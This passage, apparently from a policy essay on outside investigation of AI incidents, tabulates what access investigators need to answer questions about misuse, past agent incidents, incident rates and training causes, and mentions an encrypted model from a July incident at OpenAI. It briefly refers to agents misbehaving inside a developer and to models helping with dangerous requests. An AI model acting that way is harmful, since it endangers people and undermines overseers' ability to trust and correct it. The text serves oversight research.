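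How much access an outsider needs depends on the question:

| Question | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|
| Will a released model help with a dangerous request? | An ordinary account and protection from suspension |
| What did agents do in a past incident? | Complete transcripts and logs |
| How often do incidents happen inside a developer? | Logs of a random sample of all runs, and the number of runs |
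| Would an unreleased model do it again, or do worse? | Permission to run the model |
| Which part of training caused the behaviour? | The training data, and the means to retrain the model without parts of it |

Voluntary inquiries have so far concentrated on the second question. Answering the third would probably add the most for the least effort, because a developer could do it without letting anyone run a dangerous model, and the public would get a rate instead of a list of bad cases. Answering the last two requires the model itself. OpenAI encrypted the main model from the July incident and did not say it had deleted it, so investigators could in principle still run it if OpenAI agreed or a court ordered it.
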